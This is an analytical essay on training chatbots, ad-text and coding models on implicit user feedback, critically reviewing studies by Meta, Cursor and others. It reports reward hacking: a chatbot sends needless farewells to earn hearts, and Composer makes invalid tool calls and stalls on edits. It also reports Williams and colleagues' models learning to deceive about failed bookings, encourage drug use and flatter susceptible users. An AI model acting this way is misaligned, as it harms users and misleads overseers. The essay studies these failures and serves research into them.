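| The reward model predicts that the user | Conversation length | Replies retried | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
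| Continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| Doesn't retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Does both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least. The retention figures have margins of about 4.5 points, so if these are standard errors, the gap between the first two rows is only about twice its standard error. Still, the result casts doubt on conversation length as a measure of how much people like a chatbot. Someone may write more because the chatbot keeps misunderstanding them, while someone who leaves after getting what they wanted counts as a failure. Length also depends on speed, as adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3%.

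Retention is better evidence because none of the reward models predicted it directly. But retention measures whether people come back, which is what the company wants, and Irvine and colleagues didn't measure whether the conversations benefited users.

### Hearts and farewells

Users of Meta's AI chatbot can press and hold a message to add a heart. This is borderline implicit feedback, because the heart is deliberate, like a rating, but most people probably mean it as a friendly gesture and not as a lesson for the chatbot. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model to predict hearts, using a million messages of which 10% had one, compared with about 0.1% in normal use. Every message without a heart counted as a negative example, which is the same mistake as treating every uncopied answer as bad.

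The researchers then trained three versions of Llama 3, each with separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. The versions differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. During training, each version drafted four answers to each prompt and learned from the one with the highest score. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions and collected at least a million prompts per version.

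| Weight on hearts | Messages that got a heart | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100% | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 0.110% (+9.7%) | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.128% (+28%) | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on experts' judgments, not from users. Safety scores also fell in both versions trained on hearts, so the paper's claim that training maintained helpfulness and safety is too strong.

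The 9.7% increase is also less certain than it looks. The significance test ($p=0.034$) treats every prompt as independent, but one user may send many prompts and give many hearts. If this raised the variance by a fifth, the result would no longer be significant at the usual 5% level. The 28% increase would still be significant even if the variance were eight times as large.

The increase in farewells is an example of reward exploitation, also called reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what its designers wanted. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the one with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user typing gibberish.

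This is partly a failure of credit assignment. People often add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so a heart on a farewell may be a late reaction to a useful answer five messages earlier, but the reward model credits the farewell.

Farewells account for little of the increase in hearts, though. If messages with "bye" stay twice as likely to get a heart, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% adds only about 2 of the 28 percentage points. Most of the rest probably comes from the change in tone, since the trained versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts alone can't show whether that change is an improvement or another exploit, because that depends on what users want from the chatbot.

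### Clicks on advertisements

Meta also offers advertisers a tool that suggests new versions of their ad text. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained the model behind it on Facebook users' clicks. Advertisers had often run several texts with the same image and audience, so the researchers paired these texts and labelled the one with the higher click rate as better. A reward model trained on these pairs ranked similar texts better than one trained to predict click rates directly. This fits Joachims and colleagues' finding that clicks are more reliable as comparisons than as absolute scores. Reinforcement learning then raised the reward model's scores for the generated text, with penalties for long text and for drifting too far from the original model.

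Meta tested the model for ten weeks on 34,849 advertisers in the United States. Meta reports a click rate 6.7% higher than with a model that had only imitated selected ads, or roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1% ($p=0.03$). The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 13% for this increase.

Advertisers with the new model also created 18.5% more text variations. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that they were satisfied, but it could also explain part of the higher click rate. Meta's system favours the variations that perform best, so it does better when it has more to choose from, even if the average text is no better.

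The researchers describe clicks as a stand-in for purchases, which were too rare to give a clear signal. They don't report any effect on purchases, or whether the people who clicked were glad they did. Those people aren't the tool's customers, and a more enticing ad can benefit the advertiser while wasting the viewer's time.

### Accepting and keeping code

Programmers who use the code editor Cursor see suggested edits, which they accept by pressing Tab. They do this to get their work done, so accepting a suggestion is implicit feedback. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains its suggestion model on these responses with a policy gradient, the same family of methods as REINFORCE. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts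 with probability $p$, the expected reward for a suggestion is

$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the user is more than 25% likely to accept it. A policy gradient needs data from the current policy, so the company releases a new version to users and collects their responses before each update. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours, and the model handles over 400 million requests a day.

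Cursor reports that the new model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the old one and that users accept them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed ($0.79\times1.28=1.01$). For example, if users previously accepted 25 of 100 suggestions and rejected 75, they now accept about 25 of 79 and reject 54. Fewer interruptions are a benefit, but the figures don't show that the model writes better code. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain don't describe a randomised test or give a number of users.

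The company's coding agent, Composer, makes larger changes and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports an A/B test of a version trained on how users responded. Its edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and its responses were 10.3% faster. The post doesn't give the number of users or margins of error. The faster responses may explain some of the drop in complaints.

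Composer also found two ways to exploit the reward. The first involved invalid tool calls, such as malformed requests to read a file. The company initially discarded examples containing these calls, so Composer learned to make them on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1 and the agent succeeds 30% of the time. A valid attempt is worth $0.3-0.7=-0.4$ on average, while an invalid call is worth 0 because the example is discarded. The company fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

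Later, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. The company noticed that Composer was editing less and less, and changed the reward. In both cases, doing nothing useful earned a reward of zero, as showing no suggestion does in Tab. Zero is sensible when nobody has requested a suggestion, but someone who has asked an agent to fix a bug is worse off if it stalls.

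### When the measure is also the objective

A higher click rate or more hearts would be fairly good evidence that a system had improved if it hadn't been trained on those signals. Training on them weakens this evidence because it favours anything that raises the signals, whether or not it helps the user.

Suppose the signal is $s=q+e$, where $q$ is the quality of an answer and $e$ is its charm, meaning anything that attracts hearts without helping. If both are normally distributed with variances $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ and covariance $c$, picking answers with a higher signal changes quality by

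$$\frac{\Delta q}{\Delta s}=\frac{\sigma_q^2+c}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2+2c}$$

If quality has variance 1, charm has variance 3, and the two are uncorrelated, a quarter of the gain in the signal is quality. If charming answers tend to be worse, with covariance $c=-1.2$, that fraction becomes $-0.2/1.6=-0.125$, so quality falls as the signal rises.

A reward model can predict user behaviour accurately and still overrate answers that a chatbot could learn to produce. Han and colleagues' reward model predicted how often users would give hearts to ten versions of the chatbot, with a correlation of 0.95 between predicted and actual rates. But none of those versions had been trained directly to earn hearts, so none had learned to produce the answers the model overrates.

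Outcomes not used in training would be better evidence. These include retention weeks later, ratings by people who don't know which system they are judging, and success at the task, such as a purchase or code that passes its tests.

| Test | Later retention | Independent ratings | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irvine and colleagues | Yes, at 30 days | No | No |
| Han and colleagues | Only a correlation | Only automated scores, which fell | No |
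| Jiang and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (Tab) | No | No | No |
| Jackson and colleagues (Composer) | No | No | Partly, as edits that stay in the code |

Even the partial success in the last row may not be independent of the reward, because the post doesn't report whether edits that stayed in the code also earned reward.

Han and colleagues justify training on hearts by their link to retention. When the share of messages with hearts on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. But happier users may be more likely both to give hearts and to stay. Even if hearts caused users to stay, training increased the share of messages with hearts by only 0.028 percentage points, which would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%.

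Other companies measure retention in their live tests. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports a three-week test of a policy trained on frequent behavioural signals against the one already in use, with about 6,700 users per group. The new policy raised the share of users who came back the next day by 2.15 percentage points, or about 144 people, and the share who came back within a week by 2.60 points. Total active time didn't change, but sessions became 19% shorter, so the policy would have failed an evaluation based on session length.

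Once retention becomes the objective, it has the same weakness as any other trained signal. *SAGE* (2026) describes a system that rewrote the instructions of Ash, a mental health chatbot, to raise next-day retention. In each of eight cycles, the developers tested several candidates for about 48 hours and kept the best. Multiplying the measured gains suggests a total improvement of 29.4%, but the paper warns that this is inflated because a candidate can win by chance. For example, if four candidates are all as good as the current version and each measured gain has a random error of 2%, the winner will appear about 2% better. Eight such cycles would produce an apparent gain of about 18% with no real improvement. Separate product statistics showed a rise of 13.7%, though the app was also changing during that time. Even a real rise is ambiguous for a mental health app, since someone who recovers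 may stop using it.

Which users are included in an average also matters. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which covers chatbots that play characters, reports both how many users engage and how much those users engage. The second measure can mislead on its own. Suppose half the users spend 10 minutes with a chatbot and half spend 30, for an average of 20. If the first group leaves, the average rises to 30 minutes although nobody is better off.

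### Manipulating susceptible users

Saying "bye" too often is harmless, but a system trained on approval could also learn to influence the people who give it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested this with simulated users. The starting model was Llama 3 8B, which had already received safety training. In each round, it talked to users played by other language models, which responded with the equivalent of a thumbs up or down. It was then trained with KTO on the best- and worst-rated conversations. Thumbs are explicit feedback, but the incentive is the same for any signal the model can influence.

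There were four kinds of conversation, and harmful behaviour emerged in all of them within a few rounds:

- When users wanted support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs, the model learned to encourage them.
- When a booking tool failed, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, which users couldn't check.
- When users were unsure about a risky action, it learned to leave out the drawbacks.
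- When users asked political questions, it learned to agree with even their most extreme views.

In the first kind, the researchers also varied the share of users who would reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% did, the model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and the others appropriate advice. Susceptible users are at risk even when they are rare, because the model can adapt its answers to information about the user. The harmful answer earns the most approval in conversations with susceptible users, and the other 98% never take part in those conversations. A population average would barely show the change, because even if 90% of the answers to this group became harmful, they would make up only 1.8% of all answers.

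Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, making up as much as 75% of it, but this did little to reduce the harm. It also improved the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, which made the model look safer than it was. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of making them, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

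Williams and colleagues built susceptible users into their simulation. The background text for these users usually implied that they were gullible, though the result held without that hint. The experiment therefore shows what training does if such users exist and the model can recognise them, but not how common they are. Williams and colleagues also admit that their set-up for risky actions is unrealistic, because users who took the harmful action then had a good experience. Han and colleagues' live test offers no evidence of manipulation. However, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where it may be hard to tell whether an answer helps a vulnerable user or only pleases them.

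### Mixed objectives and held-out measures

One reply to this objection is that companies don't have to train on approval alone. Han and colleagues added rewards for helpfulness and safety, and saw no repeated farewells when hearts had the lower weight. But they applied each reward to a separate set of prompts, so on the prompts used to train for hearts, a needless "bye" could win without a penalty for unhelpfulness. The researchers suggest counting hearts only when an answer also scores highly for helpfulness, which would close this loophole but wouldn't stop manipulation that the helpfulness model also scores highly.

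Companies can also check each new version on measures that it didn't train on. Cursor runs coding tests on Composer before every release, which can be as often as every five hours. Jackson and colleagues argue that live users make exploits easier to catch, because people trying to get something done complain when the agent cheats. That is persuasive for broken tool calls, but a user who believes a false booking confirmation has no reason to complain. Held-out tests also have to cover vulnerable users. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, standard tests showed no difference between the trained and original models when 2% of users were susceptible, so developers would need to examine conversations like those in training and report results for vulnerable groups separately.

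### Inferring value from many behaviours

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, propose replacing the objective itself. They treat whether a user values an item as a hidden variable $V$, which is 1 or 0, and train a recommender to maximise

$$P(V=1\mid\text{all of the user's behaviours})$$

To give $V$ a meaning, they need one trusted signal, which they call an anchor. For notifications on Twitter, they chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value. The method uses this explicit feedback to interpret clicks, replies and other implicit signals. Maghakian and colleagues later used an angry emoji in a similar way.

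Suppose users value half of their notifications, and reply to 5% of all notifications but only 1% of those they mark "See less often". If the marked notifications are typical of the ones users don't value, users must reply to 9% of the notifications they do value, because $0.5\times9\%+0.5\times1\%=5\%$. A notification that gets a reply then has a $4.5/5=90\%$ chance of being one the user values.

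Clicks need more care, because people often click on a notification to find out what it is before they reject it. Suppose users click on 40% of all notifications but 60% of those they mark. The same calculation gives a click rate of 20% for valued notifications, so a click would lower the probability of value from 50% to 25%. Milli and colleagues avoid this by letting the chance of pressing "See less often" depend on whether the user has opened the notification. They fitted three models to three days of data from millions of users:

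| Behaviour | All behaviours independent given value | Some dependencies | "See less often" also depends on opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 0 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watch video | 0 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Click on link | 0 | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Reply | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

The numbers are the estimated probabilities that the user values the notification. Only the last model treats all these behaviours as good signs. It also distinguishes combinations that a model with a fixed weight for each behaviour can't. Spending a long time in the app gives a probability of 0.91 if the user came in through the notification, but 0.64 if they were already there.

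These estimates look sensible, but that is weak evidence that they are right, because the researchers added the last dependency after the second model gave implausible results. They also had to assume how often users value notifications, and for one part of the calculation they assumed that users value none of those sent at random and half of those chosen by Twitter's algorithm. If the algorithm attracts clicks for other reasons, the method wrongly counts those clicks as a sign of value.

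Milli and colleagues report no engagement figures because they don't regard engagement as value. They suggest comparing the estimates with surveys, and checking whether more users complain or leave once a recommender trains on those estimates. They don't report the results of either check, so it is still unknown whether users would be better off.

An anchor also works only if users can recognise what is bad for them. A user persuaded by a chatbot to take drugs may not press "See less often", and a user given a false booking confirmation won't know to press it until they reach the airport. In cases like these, the trusted signal would have to come from outside the conversation, for example from the airline's booking records.
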